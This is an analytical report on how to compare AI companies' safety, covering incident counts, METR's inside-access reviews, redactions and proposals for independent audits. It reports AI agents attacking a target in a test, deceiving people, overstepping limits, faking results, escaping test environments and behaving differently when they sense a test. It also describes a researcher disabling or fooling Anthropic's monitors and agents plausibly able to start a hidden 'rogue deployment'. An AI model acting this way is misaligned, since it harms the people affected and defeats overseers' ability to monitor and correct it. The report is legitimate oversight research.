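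The attacks do reflect on the model's judgment. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, even though it often said when asked separately that attacking would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much their behaviour would improve outside a test.

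For a ranking, we would need to know how other companies' models behave in the same scenario. A published count of incidents reflects at least four quantities:

published incidents = agent activity × rate of misbehaviour × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose company A's agents carry out 1,000 tasks and misbehave in 2% of them. The company detects 90% of these incidents and publishes all the ones it detects, for a total of 18. Company B's agents carry out 500 tasks and misbehave in 6% of them, but the company detects only 20% of these incidents and publishes half of the ones it detects, for a total of 3. Company A publishes six times as many incidents even though company B's agents are three times as likely to misbehave. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the companies has the real ones.

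Outsiders have also had more chances to find problems in models from the two highest-ranked companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, than in those from most other developers. METR, the evaluation group that surveyed safety frameworks, lists 15 reports on individual models in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Nine cover OpenAI's models and five cover Anthropic's, with two reports counted in both totals. The other three are about Chinese models, which METR tested without the developers' involvement. None covers a model from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Mistral.

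Pooling cases from several developers helps show what kinds of misbehaviour occur. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's own analysis of agent incidents drew on system cards, private reports from companies and cheating in its own tests. Those sources all depend on disclosure or access, so a count by company would have the same weakness as OpenAI's list.

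### Reviews with inside access

Inspectors who can see non-public information avoid part of this problem. The broadest review so far, in February and March 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the group had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to information such as how the companies used them. METR also ran its own benchmarks and eight open-ended challenge tasks.

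METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. They routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which they took egregious actions to gain long-term power.

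These conclusions cover the four companies together and don't rank them. METR did find that monitoring systems varied in quality, and a breakdown by company could support a ranking. Such a breakdown would need care, partly because the companies did not all face the same scrutiny. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and managed to disable or fool its monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, which stand in for a model's written reasoning. There was no equivalent exercise at the other three companies to show whether their monitors were weaker or stronger.

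The imbalance grew over the rest of the year. The table lists METR's 2026 work with each company's cooperation.

| Company | METR's work in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Joint review; test of internal monitoring; reviews of its risk reports; study of how much AI speeds up its research; evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI | Joint review; evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol; report on the Hugging Face attack, with Redwood Research |
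| Google DeepMind | Joint review |
| Meta | Joint review |
| xAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies | None listed |

METR also lists Amazon as a past partner for trial risk assessments, and xAI has given it access to models. But the four companies in the joint review are the top four in FLI's Summer 2026 edition. Companies that let inspectors in may be the more careful ones. Letting them in can also raise a grade directly, because FLI has indicators for outside testing. Either way, what we have learned from inside access so far is mostly about the companies near the top, and there is almost no such evidence on whether the others deserve their low places.

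METR's study of Anthropic's research shows how much control a company can keep over what outside assessors publish. The study lasted 11 weeks, from August to October, and METR interviewed roughly 15 employees, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where redactions affected them.

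That study measured the speed of research rather than the quality of safety work, but it led to a more direct check. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report assessed the danger from AI that automates AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. None of the three indices could have caught this, because a rater who reads only the framework can't see whether the company applies its thresholds correctly.

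A review of another part of the same risk report drew on much less evidence. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions. An index that gave equal credit for every "external review" would score this one the same as an 11-week investigation.

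Payment can also limit testers' independence. FLI's Summer 2026 reviewers noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had offered to pay outside testers, and they found almost no truly independent review of any company's safety evaluations. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though it uses free model access from developers.

### Proposals for audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) describes the same problems across the industry. Most outside assessments rely on public information and products. When assessors see non-public material, developers can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. The paper proposes audits in which outsiders with deep, secure access verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would examine the whole organisation and keep monitoring it, whereas most testing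 today focuses on a single model at release.

The indices rate companies, so auditing each organisation would check their ranking better than testing one of its models. Holding every company to the same standard matters even more. METR's joint review came close to doing this, because the same team looked at four companies in the same two months. A similar review would be the first real test of the usual order using inside evidence if it reported its findings on each company separately and included xAI and at least one Chinese developer.

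METR's proposal focuses on how a company handles incidents, whether its agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up its research. After the Hugging Face attack, METR also called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. This would help with counting incidents, because investigators could find out how often similar behaviour had gone unnoticed.

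Companies can currently refuse all of this. *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, reports that six US House members from both parties proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits. The Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors. If the audits covered how companies protect model weights and the auditors published each company's results, those results could show whether Google DeepMind's security is better than its scores suggest.
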